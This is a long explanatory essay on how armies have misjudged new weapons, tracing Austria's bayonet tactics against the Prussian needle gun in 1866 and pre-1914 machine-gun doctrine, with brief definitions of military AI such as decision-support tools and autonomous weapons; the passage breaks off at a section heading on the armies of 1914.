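# Why militaries misjudge new weapons, and what that predicts for military AI

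## What does it mean for a military to misjudge a new weapon?

Armed forces have to decide what a new weapon is good for before they can be sure. They choose whether to buy it, which units should have it and how those units should fight with it. They usually make these choices in peacetime, guessing about the enemy they will face, and they have often been wrong. Historians and political scientists have studied such mistakes about breech-loading rifles in the 1860s, machine guns and aircraft before 1914, and bombers and tanks between the world wars. Armed forces now face the same choices about artificial intelligence.

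Doctrine is a military's settled and taught ideas about how to fight with the forces it has, from how an infantry company attacks a hill to how an air force means to win a war. If an army buys a better rifle but keeps its doctrine, its soldiers are better armed but fight the same way as before.

Military innovation is a major change in how a force is organised, equipped and meant to fight, whether or not the change makes the force better. This differs from ordinary speech, where "innovation" is a word of praise. Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* (2022) quotes a definition by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, who refer to changes in warfare "designed to increase" a military's ability to generate power. A change designed to do that can still fail. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, studied such failures in the dissertation *Military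 Magic* and concluded that innovation is not a trustworthy measure of military power.

Adoption lag is the time between a weapon becoming available and a force using it with suitable doctrine, organisation and training. It is hard to measure because both the start and end dates are open to argument.

### From invention to effective use

A weapon passes through several stages before a force can use it effectively in battle. Someone invents it, and a government buys it in small or large numbers. The force issues it to units, deciding whether it belongs to the infantry, the artillery or a new branch. Officers work out a doctrine for it, and troops train until they can follow that doctrine under fire. The order can vary. Troops often receive a weapon before anyone has settled how to fight with it, and some of the best doctrine has come out of their experiments.

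The aircraft carrier shows how much time can separate the stages. The Royal Navy had a ship that launched aeroplanes, HMS Furious, in 1917. Navies then spent the years between the wars working out how to use such a ship, as Inkstick Media recounts. In the United States, experiments at sea, war games and pressure from naval aviators gradually turned the carrier from a spotter for the battleships' guns into a mobile airfield. Japan reached a similar conclusion, and both countries got more out of the carrier than Britain, which had invented it. Even so, nobody could be certain that the carrier's reach mattered more than the battleship's guns until the Second World War was under way.

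That makes an adoption lag of roughly a quarter of a century, but only part of it was slow thinking. The rest was a wait for better aircraft, because the aeroplanes of 1917 could not do what those of 1941 did. Adoption lags are hard to interpret for almost every weapon, since the version a force neglected early on was usually worse than the one that later won battles.

Buying tends to happen faster than the later stages. Weapons spread through arms sales, imitation and commercial products with military uses, while the doctrines for using them "rarely diffuse as quickly or easily", according to E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion*. Scholars of the subject call the weapons "hardware" and the tactics, attitudes and organisation "software", and generally agree that the software is much harder to acquire. Counting a country's tanks or drones therefore gives a poor idea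 of how well it will fight with them.

### Four ways to be wrong

"Misjudging a weapon" can mean at least four different errors, and they call for different cures.

A military can underrate a weapon and reject or underfund it. For example, the 2026 article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how the US Congress's audit office criticised the satellite navigation project that became GPS in 1977 because its intended users had not formally established that they needed it.

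A military can misjudge a new weapon by buying it and then using it the old way. At Le Cateau on 26 August 1914, a British commander lined up five brigades of guns in the open, within 200 metres of the infantry's front line, although younger officers had long urged the army to fire from cover at targets the gunners could not see. The example comes from the Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For?*, which draws on work by Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general.

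A military can draw the wrong lesson from another country's war. Some foreign officers who watched Japan beat Russia in 1904–05 concluded that a determined attacker would always wear down a defence. By Bailey's account, however, the Japanese attacks succeeded only where Russian morale gave way.

A military can also overrate a weapon. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles using electromagnetism instead of explosives. It gave up the project in 2021, when the barrels were wearing out too fast and its ships didn't have enough electrical power.

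These errors occur at different stages. A military that underrates a weapon does not buy it. One that uses a new weapon in old ways has already bought it but has the wrong doctrine and training, which a bigger budget will not fix. A wrong lesson from a foreign war can lead a military to buy the wrong thing or train for the wrong battle. A military that overrates a weapon commits money and troops to it before anyone has shown that it works. The same military can make several of these errors at once, as when an army expects too much of its tanks and also sends them forward without infantry.

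A force can even overrate and underrate the same weapon over different periods, so anyone who calls a weapon overrated should say by when it was expected to deliver. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* cites the futurist Roy Amara's rule of thumb that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. GPS fits the second half of this rule well. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a soldier's GPS receiver weighed eight kilograms and was awkward to use. Today nearly every American vehicle and delivery system depends on GPS, and the US military worries that it relies on it too much.

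### Why peacetime judgement is hard

A company that makes the wrong product finds out when customers do not buy it. The strategist Edward Luttwak, in *Reinventing Military Innovation*, points out that a peacetime military gets no such market penalty for innovating too little, too much or in the wrong direction. Its real test is combat, and it may go decades without any. Exercises are a partial substitute. They can show whether a radio works in the rain or how long a division takes to cross a river, but they cannot reproduce a clever enemy trying to kill the participants. The most realistic exercises are also expensive and sometimes fatal.

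Success in a small war also doesn't settle whether a military has judged a new weapon correctly. An article in Small Wars Journal describes innovations that had done well in the fighting of the day but had never met the conditions they were meant for, those of the next major war. Success against a weak opponent is evidence, but perhaps not of how a weapon would perform in a major war, which is what planners most need to know.

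Planners also have to guess who the next enemy will be and how that enemy will fight. The political scientist Stephen Rosen called an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it a "theory of victory." A weapon can look excellent under one theory and useless under another. Christopher Tuck (2023), who teaches strategy at King's College London, doubts that there is a single future war to predict. He describes most wars as races between the two sides to correct the mistaken assumptions they started with. On this view, a force should care more about how quickly it can notice its wrong guesses than about avoiding them.

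A military can also misjudge a new weapon by failing to foresee how the enemy will respond. In the early 1970s the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads, aimed at separate targets. American engineers had judged the weapon itself correctly, but officials expected to keep the advantage for a generation. The Soviet Union soon had the same technology, on bigger missiles that could carry more warheads. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses the case to illustrate the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage.

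A military can also misjudge how much a new weapon will weaken the rest of its force. Money and skilled people that go to a new capability come out of an old one, which may be what the next war demands. *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) cites a worry of that time that new US investment in advanced technology might erode the counterinsurgency skills the military had spent a decade learning. It adds that new capabilities bring new weak points, since a force that relies on satellites gives its enemy satellites to attack. Kuo's *Military Magic* describes innovation as a balance between creating new ways of fighting and destroying old ones, with a standing risk of destroying more than it creates. No one can calculate that balance in peacetime, because a planner who knows exactly what a tank regiment costs still can't know what the cavalry regiment it replaced would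 have been worth in the next war.

The people who supply the information usually have a stake in the answer, too. A programme manager competing for funds has little reason to be candid about a project's faults, and an established branch has little reason to welcome a weapon that might replace it. Luttwak expects armed forces to filter out or delay technologies that threaten their existing structure. A minister may therefore hear exaggerated promises from one office and exaggerated doubts from another, with no combat evidence to show which is closer to the truth.

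### Two traps in reading the record

A decision can be wrong without being stupid, but hindsight makes it hard to tell the difference. The standard example is the Russo-Japanese War, which had trenches, barbed wire and machine guns. Ten years later, European armies attacked into the same defenses and suffered terribly. Every great power had sent observers to the earlier war, and staff officers had studied their reports in great detail, according to HistoryNet, which calls the popular belief that the generals paid no attention laughable. The reports were ambiguous because defensive fire had killed enormous numbers of men, yet the side that kept attacking had won.

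Nordlund (2013) traces the verdict of "lessons not learned" to military historians writing after 1918, among them B. H. Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller. They knew how the First World War had gone, and both were campaigning for a different kind of army. An officer in 1906 did not have that knowledge or that cause. It is fairer to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it, what else they could have done with the money, and whether anyone with the same evidence chose better.

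Some decisions fail even that test. At Le Cateau two battery commanders thought their positions untenable and moved their guns behind cover, and Brigadier General John Headlam, who commanded the division's artillery, ordered them forward again. The better choice was available that same morning, to men on the same field. Headlam had also helped to block the new method before the war. The Modern War Institute adds a detail that should make anyone cautious about official histories: the regimental history covering those years notes only that firing from cover had been impractical before 1914, and its author was Headlam. (Headlam was also among the officers who quickly modernised British gunnery in 1915, so this is not a simple story of a fool.)

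The other trap is that people remember some cases more than others. Suppose an army turns down twenty inventions in a generation, and nineteen of them would have been useless. Historians will write about the twentieth, and their readers will conclude that armies reject good weapons, even though this army was right nineteen times out of twenty. That average is not much of a defence if rejecting the twentieth lost it a war. Weapons that an army tried and sensibly dropped leave few traces, and so do sound weapons that it bought and used competently.

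Old and new equipment normally serve side by side, so a force that keeps an old weapon has not necessarily misjudged the new one. The German army of the Second World War used more horses than the British army of the First, yet popular accounts of Germany's defeat of France in 1940 credit Germany with modern ideas and France with outdated ones. Tuck, borrowing a point from the historian Michael Neiberg, notes that much military history tries to explain why the winners won and the losers lost. This can tempt writers to judge whose ideas were modern by who won. Academic studies of innovation, by contrast, have tended to concentrate on changes that worked.

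Famous cases can show how a misjudgement comes about and which conditions made it more likely, but not how often militaries misjudge weapons, because nobody has compiled a full list of their decisions, good and bad.

### What military AI covers

"Military AI" is a loose label for many kinds of software, and three of them matter most here.

Decision-support systems sort information or propose targets and plans, while people formally make the decisions. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017. Its software searches drone and satellite images for objects such as vehicles and buildings and flags possible threats for human analysts.

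An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Whether a system is an autonomous weapon or decision support depends more on the procedure for using it than on its software. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* mentions a target-identification program for a robotic tank called Ripsaw. The program's promoters said it could tell armed people from unarmed ones. The program is decision support if a soldier must approve each shot, but part of an autonomous weapon if the vehicle may fire on the program's output alone.

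The third kind is the general-purpose language model used in staff work. Staff officers can use it to search, summarise and draft the documents that headquarters work depends on, or to help compare plans. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models, and commercial laboratories build them mainly for civilian customers. The Pentagon's earlier tools for this work were narrower. GAMECHANGER, for example, searches and analyses thousands of policy documents to help officials check whether their programmes comply with the rules.

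## Why did Austria send bayonet columns against breech-loading rifles in 1866?

In the summer of 1866, Prussia and Austria fought a seven-week war over which of them would lead the German states. Prussian infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, a rifle loaded at the breech, or rear end of the barrel. Austrian infantry carried the Lorenz, a good modern rifle loaded at the muzzle. Austria's commanders knew fairly accurately what the needle gun could do, but they still ordered their men to cross open ground in dense columns and win with the bayonet. They believed their defeat by France seven years earlier had taught them to fight this way.

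### The needle gun and the Lorenz

To load a Lorenz, a soldier poured powder down the barrel, rammed a bullet on top of it and fitted a percussion cap. Loading a muzzle-loader of this type took ten to fifteen separate movements, according to Németh's (2018) Hungarian dissertation on Habsburg rifles and infantry tactics, *Az Osztrák Császárság és az Osztrák-Magyar Monarchia gyalogsági puskáinak és elemi harcászatának fejlődése*. Nikolaus Dreyse combined bullet, powder and primer in one paper cartridge. The primer sat at the base of the wad that held the bullet, with the powder behind it, as American Rifleman's *Dreyse Needle Rifle* explains. When the soldier pulled the trigger, a long needle ran through the powder and struck the primer. Loading his rifle took five movements: he drew back the needle's housing, opened the bolt, put in a cartridge, closed the bolt and pushed the housing forward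 to cock the spring.

Prussia took thirty-two years to equip its regular army with this rifle after Dreyse first offered it, though development, secrecy and the limits of a single factory account for a good part of the delay. When Dreyse took his system to the war ministry in 1827, every European army still used flintlocks, and the ministry thought it too big a leap. At a demonstration in 1836, his brother Rudolph threw a handful of sand into the open bolt and then hit the target with all seven remaining shots. The ministry ordered 60,000 rifles in 1840 and hid the first ones in arsenals under the name "light percussion rifle". Troops began to receive them in 1848, and the regular army was fully supplied only in 1859.

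The finished weapon had real faults. The breech didn't seal properly, so after several shots, escaping gas burned the face of a man aiming from the shoulder, according to Military History Matters' *Back to the Drawing Board*. The needle was inside the explosion at every shot and soon wore out, according to Military History Denmark's *The Dreyse rifle*. The rifle also had a short range. Wagner, a US Army officer, put its accurate range at no more than 300 yards in *The Campaign of Königgrätz* (1889). An officer comparing specifications could reasonably have preferred the Lorenz.

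Németh test-fired both rifles and found that the specifications were a poor guide. Infantry of the period mostly fought at less than 250 metres, where the two rifles were equally accurate. The ranges below come from Military History Matters, and the other figures are Németh's.

| | Dreyse needle gun | Lorenz |
|---|---|---|
| Movements to load | 5 | 10–15 |
| Shots a minute | 6–7 aimed, 10–12 in rapid fire | 2–3 |
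| Effective range | 600 m at best | about 1,000 m |
| Time to use up 60 rounds | 12–15 minutes, or 5–6 in rapid fire | 20–30 minutes |

Firing position mattered as much as speed. An Austrian had to stand, or at least kneel, to reload, while a Prussian could reload lying down behind cover. *From the Lorenz Gun of Königgrätz to the Ordnance Weapon M1895* gives this as the reason the Lorenz's longer range was of so little use in 1866.

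### What Austria learned from losing to France

In 1859 France and Piedmont beat Austria in northern Italy, in bloody battles at Magenta and Solferino. Austria had started to issue the Lorenz, which Németh considers the most advanced muzzle-loading rifle of its day, but many regiments did not have it yet and the army had no proper system of target practice. The French charged with the bayonet and won. According to HistoryNet, the war convinced generals that the battlefield had changed very little. But it had shown only that good rifles do not stop a charge when the men firing them are badly trained and badly led.

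Austria's new drill regulations of 1862 largely copied the French. The Austrians reasoned that because rifles now killed accurately at long range, it was dangerous to linger in front of them. Columns should therefore cross the ground at a run, re-form 100 to 150 metres from the enemy, fire two or three volleys and charge. They called this *Stoßtaktik*, or shock tactics. They believed that better rifles made the bayonet more important, which was reasonable if the enemy could fire only two or three times a minute.

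The column also suited the army's recruits. Austria's conscripts came from many nationalities, and Battlefield Anomalies' *The Battle of Königgrätz Revisited* argues that the dense formation was partly meant to keep nervous young men together and give them confidence. A breech-loader was most useful to soldiers who could spread out, pick their own targets and decide when to shoot. Németh points out that this called for better-prepared privates and a new kind of sergeant, so Austria would have had to pay for more than the rifles.

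Armies of the time wanted a cheap, sturdy rifle, and many officers saw some benefit in a slow rate of fire, because a soldier's sixty cartridges had to last the whole battle. Their concern was reasonable, since a Prussian firing as fast as he could would have used up his cartridges in a few minutes. Prussia dealt with this through discipline. A British magazine reported in August 1866, in a passage American Rifleman quotes, that soldiers had orders to fire no more than five times a minute, even in the heaviest fighting.

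Money must have influenced all these choices, although the evidence is clearer for cannon than for rifles. Wagner puts Austria's national debt at nearly $1.55 billion, against $210 million for Prussia, and says Austria ran a deficit every year. When Prussia introduced a steel breech-loading field gun in 1861, Austria kept to muzzle-loaders made of familiar materials. Ultima Project's *The Austrian M.1863 rifled muzzle-loading field gun (4-pdr)* (2018) reports that the army considered steel too expensive. For rifles, Németh lists cost and fragility as general objections to breech-loaders, which is weaker evidence of what decided Austria's choice.

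Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, judged the same evidence better. Writing in 1861 about the 1859 war in Italy, he concluded that a determined attacker would fail against an equally determined defender who stood still and shot, and that the first bold "hurrah" could easily be the last. He had the advantage of an army with needle guns. But Austria's own experience at Solferino also hinted at the strength of defence. The Austrian corps that did best there had fought a stubborn defence, though against the Piedmontese and not the French. Its commander was Ludwig von Benedek, who would lead Austria's northern army in 1866. Austria was also slow to study its defeat in public. Its official history of the war came out in 1872, according to *The Austrian Army in the War of 1859*.

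Benedek's tactical instructions of May 1866, which Németh describes, are the best evidence of Austrian thinking. Benedek expected the Prussians to prolong the firefight, use cover, reinforce their firing line at the decisive moment and try to outflank him, all of which was sound. He then reasoned that Prussian soldiers trusted their rifle so much that they overrated shooting, and that he could break that trust by not wasting time on a firefight. A few good marksmen and all the available artillery would prepare the attack. The infantry would then close quickly to 200 or 300 paces (150 to 225 metres) and charge from there, at or inside the needle gun's basic sight setting of 300 paces.

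Németh argues that Benedek understood the rifle but misread the tactics the Prussians had built around it. He thought their skirmish line was a thin screen like his own army's, to be pushed aside before the main fight, and he expected the Prussians to finish with a bayonet charge in column. He did not realize that the firing line could stop an attack by itself. Austria had fought beside Prussia against Denmark in 1864 and had two years to study what the needle gun did there. Benedek's instructions cite that war repeatedly, but Németh finds that their principles come from the war of 1859.

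### How the two systems met

*International analysis of battlefield performance in the Austro-Prussian War, 1866–1870* (Bennett, 2022) describes an almost perfect fit between Austria's weaknesses and Prussia's strengths. Prussian infantry moved in small company columns and spread out before contact, while the Austrians advanced in large battalion columns, trying to cross the dangerous ground and fight hand to hand.

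Suppose a column needs two minutes to cover the last 225 metres. In that time, a defender can fire four to six shots with a Lorenz rifle. With a needle gun, he can fire twelve to fourteen aimed shots, or more than twenty if he aims less carefully. The column is a dense target, and most of its men cannot shoot back because their comrades are in the way. Németh estimates that only about a fifth of an Austrian force in this formation could use its rifles. Breech-loaders would not have let the other four-fifths fire.

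The decisive battle came on 3 July near Königgrätz in Bohemia, with more than 430,000 men on the field. Moltke planned for his First Army to pin the Austrians while the Second Army, half a day's march away, attacked their right flank, as Welsh recounts for Warfare History Network. During the morning, two Austrian corps sent battalion after battalion into a wood called the Swiepwald, where a single Prussian division was holding out. This drew the two corps away from the flank they should have been guarding, which was where the Second Army arrived. According to an unsigned summary on museum-digital, two Prussian divisions broke 38 of 49 Austrian battalions in the wood and at the nearby village of Chlum.

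The usual figures for losses are about 9,000 Prussians and about 44,000 Austrians and Saxons. Those totals overstate the needle gun's effect, because nearly half of the Austrian and Saxon losses were prisoners, and an army has that many men captured when an enemy gets behind it. Without the prisoners, the ratio falls from almost five to one to between two and three to one.

Some of Austria's German allies offer a rough comparison, since they too had muzzle-loaders but did not all charge. Bennett finds that Bavaria and Hanover, which fought more defensively and in line, generally suffered less humiliating defeats than contingents that imitated the Austrians. This suggests that the column was a large part of the trouble, but the allies also met different Prussian troops on different ground. At Langensalza, where the Hanoverians won, many of the Prussians were reservists who also carried muzzle-loaders.

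### How far the rifle explains the result

The needle gun explains Austria's heavy casualties in attack better than it explains Austria's defeat in the war. At Trautenau on 27 June, an Austrian corps drove a Prussian one from the field but lost more than three times as many men. No army can sustain such losses for long, even when it wins, but under competent high command the Austrians might have held out for more than seven weeks.

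Much of Prussia's advantage was in place before the fighting began. Wagner reports that Prussia mobilised 490,000 men in fourteen days in May, and had 325,000 of them on the enemy's frontiers by 5 June. Austria had begun ten weeks earlier and was still far from ready on that date. Prussian recruits had also been to school. Wagner repeats a story from the French military attaché in Berlin about Prussian soldiers who met Austrian prisoners so ignorant that they hardly knew right from left. This is the winning side's story, but education does matter more when a private has to choose his own target and ration his own cartridges.

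Austrian generalship was poor. Wawro's *The Austro-Prussian War* (1997) describes the "awful ineptitude" of the Austrian staff (quoted in HistoryNet's review). In the English summary of the dissertation *The development of infantry rifles and basic military tactic of the Austrian Empire* (2018), Németh accepts that Austrian infantry had no good tactical answer to the breech-loader. Németh also lists problems that a better rifle would not have fixed: Austria's slow deployment, the late arrival of its commander, and Benedek's failure to attack the separate Prussian armies one at a time before they could surround him.

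Dredger, in *Tactics and Procurement in the Habsburg Military, 1866-1918*, blames Austria's decision to take the offensive, both strategically and tactically, against an enemy with better weapons. This seems right about the infantry. Battlefield Anomalies goes further and argues that tiers of trenches, with men at the back reloading and passing rifles forward, would have beaten off every frontal attack at Königgrätz. That may be true, but Moltke's plan did not depend on frontal attacks succeeding.

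### What foreign observers made of it

The British press had mostly expected an Austrian victory, or at least a long war. By 7 July British military weeklies were crediting the breech-loader for Prussia's success, but by autumn they were writing about Prussian discipline and speed of movement instead. Bennett, who read military journals and pamphlets from several countries published between 1866 and 1870, finds that the "rifle alone" explanation was strongest in Britain. French officers left that explanation to laymen and mocked the sudden English infatuation with the rifle. Most German and Austrian writers treated the needle gun as one part of a system, and many of them named *Stoßtaktik* (shock tactics) as a cause of Austria's defeat.

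Few observers went on to work out how infantry should now attack. London's Royal United Service Institution, a society for officers, bought scale models of the battlefields but held lectures on the mechanical merits of different rifles. Colonel Edward Hamley, Britain's leading military historian, revised his textbook in 1869 and called the changes "not radical". In his next edition, after the war of 1870, he reported that columns under rifle fire had broken up into swarms of skirmishers. An anonymous Prussian pamphlet, the *Tactical Retrospect*, had described the same thing happening in 1866, and British newspapers had noticed it.

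The Prussians did not much like the pamphlet either. It proposed abolishing formations larger than a company and having men fire as they advanced in open order. Bronsart von Schellendorf, a general staff officer, published a semi-official reply, rumoured to be by Moltke, that defended the existing formations and the closing bayonet charge. Few Prussian writers asked whether their company columns had seemed so effective because the Austrians kept charging them.

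France moved fastest, dropping its assault columns and adopting a breech-loader and trenches. It refused to copy the flexible Prussian company because French officers feared disorder if captains and sergeants began making decisions, and some held that the bayonet was the French soldier's natural weapon. One writer proposed that the strongest men carry man-high bulletproof shields of steel or aluminium at the edges of an attacking column.

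Almost everyone outside Prussia misjudged the artillery. Wagner says Prussia's guns in 1866 were mainly steel breech-loaders, whereas Németh calls the old smoothbore six-pounder the backbone of the batteries. Either way, the Prussian gunners used them badly. They marched too far back, came into action late and fired from too far away, while the Austrians handled their rifled muzzle-loaders boldly and did well. Observers therefore tended to judge the guns by how each army had used them. A French author wrote that the Prussian steel cannon could not bear comparison with Austria's guns, and several Austrians wanted to bring back some smoothbores. Prussian critics mostly found little wrong with the equipment and blamed the handling. They asked for great masses of guns acting together at the decisive point.

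### The sequel in 1870

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the French had the better rifle. The Chassepot was a needle gun like the Prussian Dreyse, but it fixed the Dreyse's main faults with a rubber seal at the breech and a sturdier firing pin. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Chassepot rifle (1884.27.72)* gives its range as 1,300 yards. France also had the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun. French infantry in trenches inflicted heavy casualties on German troops advancing in close order.

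Prussia could hardly have beaten France in 1870 without its artillery. It had spent four years rebuilding its artillery doctrine. Its batteries now concentrated their fire from separate positions, using shells that burst on impact, and were as destructive to entrenched French infantry as the needle gun had been to the Austrian columns. A French regimental lecture of 1869 had recommended using artillery at between 600 and 1,200 metres, which Bennett calls a fundamental misunderstanding of modern war. As in 1866, the weapon was only part of the reason for the defeat, since French strategy and command were also poor.

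Even the winners had not settled how infantry should fight against the new weapons. After two victorious wars, and heavy losses to the French Chassepot rifle, the army of the new German Empire still used columns on battlefields that breech-loading rifles and artillery could cover entirely with fire.

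## Did armies ignore the machine gun before 1914?

Every major army had bought machine guns by 1914, but they mostly lacked a good idea of how to use them, a problem that goes back to a French weapon of 1870. In the popular account of the First World War, conservative generals refused to buy machine guns and then sent their infantry to attack them. Some scholars tell a version of this story. Carlson (2008), in *From Spion Kop to the Somme*, argues that Britain's senior officers had seen modern firepower at work in Africa and that almost all of them rejected the lesson.

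### The mitrailleuse

The mitrailleuse, or "grapeshot shooter", was a volley gun with a cluster of barrels that fired in quick succession before the crew reloaded. It sat on an artillery carriage and could fire about 370 rounds a minute. According to Kenny's *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War* (2017), the French kept it so secret that their own high command did not know how to organise it. Just as war with Prussia broke out, the army replaced one in three of its six-cannon batteries with a battery of ten mitrailleuses, which had no greater range than the Chassepot, the French infantry's rifle.

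Prussian gunners could therefore destroy the mitrailleuses from a safe distance. At Spicheren one battery lasted only minutes. At Gravelotte, where the Prussians attacked well-entrenched French infantry in mass formations, mitrailleuses and Chassepots helped inflict more than 20,000 casualties, though the French still had to withdraw. Nobody can say how many of those the mitrailleuse caused, but it clearly did better beside infantry in a defensive position than in an artillery duel.

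After watching the French use the weapon badly, the German high command concluded that the weapon itself was poor and showed little interest in machine guns until the late 1890s. Other armies had hand-cranked guns such as the American Gatling, patented in 1862, which were heavy, tended to jam and were also mounted on artillery carriages. According to Forgotten Weapons' review of David Armstrong's history *Bullets and Bureaucrats*, the US Army compared its Gatlings with cannon firing canister, judged them inferior and stored them in forts. It issued almost no ammunition for practice, so nobody learned what else the guns could do.

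### What Maxim changed

The gunner on a Gatling turned a crank to work the mechanism. In 1883 Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor, designed a gun that used the energy of its own recoil instead. Each shot drove the barrel and firing mechanism backwards. A spring stored some of that energy and pushed them forward again, while the mechanism loaded the next cartridge from a belt. The gun kept firing for as long as the gunner pressed the trigger and the belt lasted, and a water jacket kept the barrel from overheating.

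Armies were slow to adopt the machine gun until small-calibre, smokeless cartridges became available in the late 1880s. 1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015), an encyclopedia article by Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum, explains that these high-velocity cartridges made the gun deadlier and easier to conceal. A gun firing hundreds of rounds a minute with the old black powder would have made enough smoke to hide the target from its crew and show the enemy where to aim. Any machine gun an officer turned down in 1885 was a much worse weapon than those armies had in 1914.

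Britain bought its first Maxims in 1887. From 1890 it issued one to each infantry battalion, a unit of about a thousand men, for instruction. According to vickersmg.blog, a website about British machine guns, some battalions still had none in 1897, and the allotment rose to two per battalion in 1909. In November 1912 the army adopted the Vickers, a smaller, lighter gun that worked on the same principle as the Maxim. It was still replacing its Maxims when war began (Fisher 2023, *Provisioning the requirement*).

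The soldier and historian J. F. C. Fuller famously complained in 1923 that a British battalion had two machine guns in 1899 and still had two in 1914, only because of tradition. But if the army only reached two per battalion in 1909, it had doubled the number five years before the war.

### Lessons from Africa and Manchuria

Britain's colonial wars taught its officers that machine guns worked against a particular kind of enemy. Lord Chelmsford, who used Gatlings against the Zulus in 1879, called them most valuable for expeditions like his and wanted them assigned to the infantry rather than the artillery. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed 11,000 opponents and lost 48 of its own men. Carlson presents the battle as a convincing demonstration of the machine gun, though rifles and artillery did some of the killing. The Sudanese had charged in masses across open ground,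 which British officers did not expect European troops to do.

The South African War of 1899–1902 seemed to confirm their doubts. The Boers fired from behind cover and offered few good targets. At Modder River the Scots Guards pushed their machine guns forward with the infantry, and Boer automatic cannon destroyed them in less than five minutes. The machine guns also jammed often. In 1901 a committee meant to assess their future did not discuss them. Kenny, drawing on the historian Spencer Jones, concludes that the army never solved the tactical problem in South Africa. An instructor at the School of Musketry, the army's shooting school at Hythe in Kent, later blamed untrained crews, clumsy carriages and poor tactical handling, but most officers thought less of the gun itself.

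In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides had modern weapons, and foreign observers reported at length on what machine guns did. Major Joseph Kuhn, an American engineer with the Japanese army, urged the US Army to give machine guns "serious and prompt consideration". A writer in a German military weekly estimated in 1908 that six machine guns had the firepower of a battalion. Lieutenant General Sir Ian Hamilton, a British observer, mentioned them in his official report but not in his bestselling memoir. The Japanese had won by attacking, however, and many readers gave that more weight than the reports about machine guns.

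The war had more effect on purchasing. Cornish credits the fighting in Manchuria with hastening purchases across Europe, and between 1905 and 1908 Germany gave each infantry regiment a company of six machine guns.

### What British generals said

Records of the British General Staff's annual conferences show that some senior officers wanted to use machine guns more widely. In 1909 Brigadier General A. J. Murray, the director of military training, described himself as "a warm advocate of the extended use of machine guns" and said the army had not studied them enough. Henry Rawlinson and Douglas Haig, both later senior commanders on the Western Front, supported him. But the army allowed each gun only 3,500 rounds a year for practice, which a Maxim firing continuously could use up in about eight minutes.

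Some officers did behave as the popular story has it. On one exercise Lieutenant Edward Spears took six Maxims up a hill, fired blanks at a cavalry brigade lined up 1,000 yards away and reported that he had destroyed it. The brigade's commander, Brigadier General Kavanagh, accused him of lacking the cavalry spirit and made him walk back to barracks. (Kenny allows that Kavanagh may have meant that real cavalry would have charged the guns.)

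In 1909 the School of Musketry asked for six machine guns per battalion instead of two, but the army refused. Sir James Edmonds, who wrote Britain's official history of the war, blamed a lack of money. Dominick Graham, a later historian, replied that a War Office finance official had offered more machine guns to General Sir William Nicholson, the Chief of the General Staff, who turned them down. Both accounts are probably partly true. Britain spent most of its defence money on the navy, and the army could have had more machine guns but chose to re-equip its artillery before its infantry.

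Major N. R. McMahon, the school's chief instructor, also wanted eight light machine guns per battalion to go forward with the leading infantry. Brigadier General Lancelot Kiggell expressed the prevailing belief in the offensive when he wrote, "Victory is won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it." McMahon lost the argument and instead trained riflemen to fire fifteen aimed shots a minute. Light machine guns would have been hard to get anyway, since very few existed at the time. The Lewis gun, which British infantry later carried, entered service with the Belgian army only in 1913.

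### Parker and Applin

Captain John Henry Parker of the US Army had worked out much of the missing doctrine by 1899. As a lieutenant in Cuba the year before, he had used Gatlings to keep Spanish defenders' heads down while American infantry stormed San Juan Hill. Theodore Roosevelt, who fought there, thought Parker deserved more credit than any other man in the campaign. Parker's 1899 book proposed a separate machine-gun corps, with its own officers and training, that would fire over the heads of advancing infantry.

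He also gave the army several reasons to say no. The corps he proposed would have needed nearly 6,000 men for every 100,000 in the field, at a time when the whole US Army had fewer than 40,000. He claimed in print that some artillery officers in Cuba had left the field after firing three rounds, but had to retract the claim because they had fired more than a hundred and withdrawn under orders. A general called him "a pestiferous, immodest ass" but admitted his ability.

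In 1908 Parker led an experimental company in California and sent his proposals straight to Roosevelt, who was by then president. Roosevelt asked Congress for a machine-gun company in every regiment, but Congress would not pay for the extra officers.

After a brief trial, the American army then adopted the Benét-Mercié, which was much easier to carry than its Maxims, and discovered too late that the new gun was less accurate and fired more slowly. According to Forgotten Weapons, the army had gone from using machine guns as artillery to using an automatic rifle as a heavy machine gun. Its troops reached France in the First World War with almost no machine-gun training.

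Captain R. V. K. Applin made a similar case in Britain, with better evidence. His *Machine-Gun Tactics* (1910) reports a 1904 test at the South African school of musketry. Forty-two trained riflemen and one Maxim fired for a minute at figures 1,000 yards away, without being told the range.

| | 42 rifles | 1 Maxim |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds fired | 408 | 228 |
| Hits | 62 | 69 |
| Figures hit | 27 | 32 |

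Applin valued one machine gun at fifty rifles or more. He thought its small size mattered even more, because fifty riflemen filled fifty yards of front and a machine gun filled less than two. If the gunner was hit, another man could take over without loss of accuracy. Applin wanted to combine the guns of several battalions in batteries under one trained officer in peacetime, because nobody could improvise a battery from separate pairs of guns once the fighting started.

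Senior officers disagreed about putting machine guns in permanent groups. At the 1910 staff conference, Brigadier General W. R. Robertson argued that chances to use the guns were brief and local, so a battalion whose guns belonged to such a group would often miss those chances. His objection was sensible for a war of movement.

Applin recalled in his memoirs that a general who had reviewed the book for the War Office told him it was ahead of its time and should be put away for ten years. The US Army bought most of the first edition and used it as a textbook.

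Kenny regards Parker and Applin as innovators whom their superiors ignored, and credits Parker with ideas that the British took up during the war. But neither man was right about everything. Applin saw the machine gun as essentially a cavalry weapon, to be carried on pack-horses with mounted crews. When the US Army tried Parker's methods for firing at targets the gunners could not see, observers could not tell where the bullets were landing unless the ground was bare. A general in 1910 could not easily have known which of the two men's proposals would prove useful.

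### The armies of 1914

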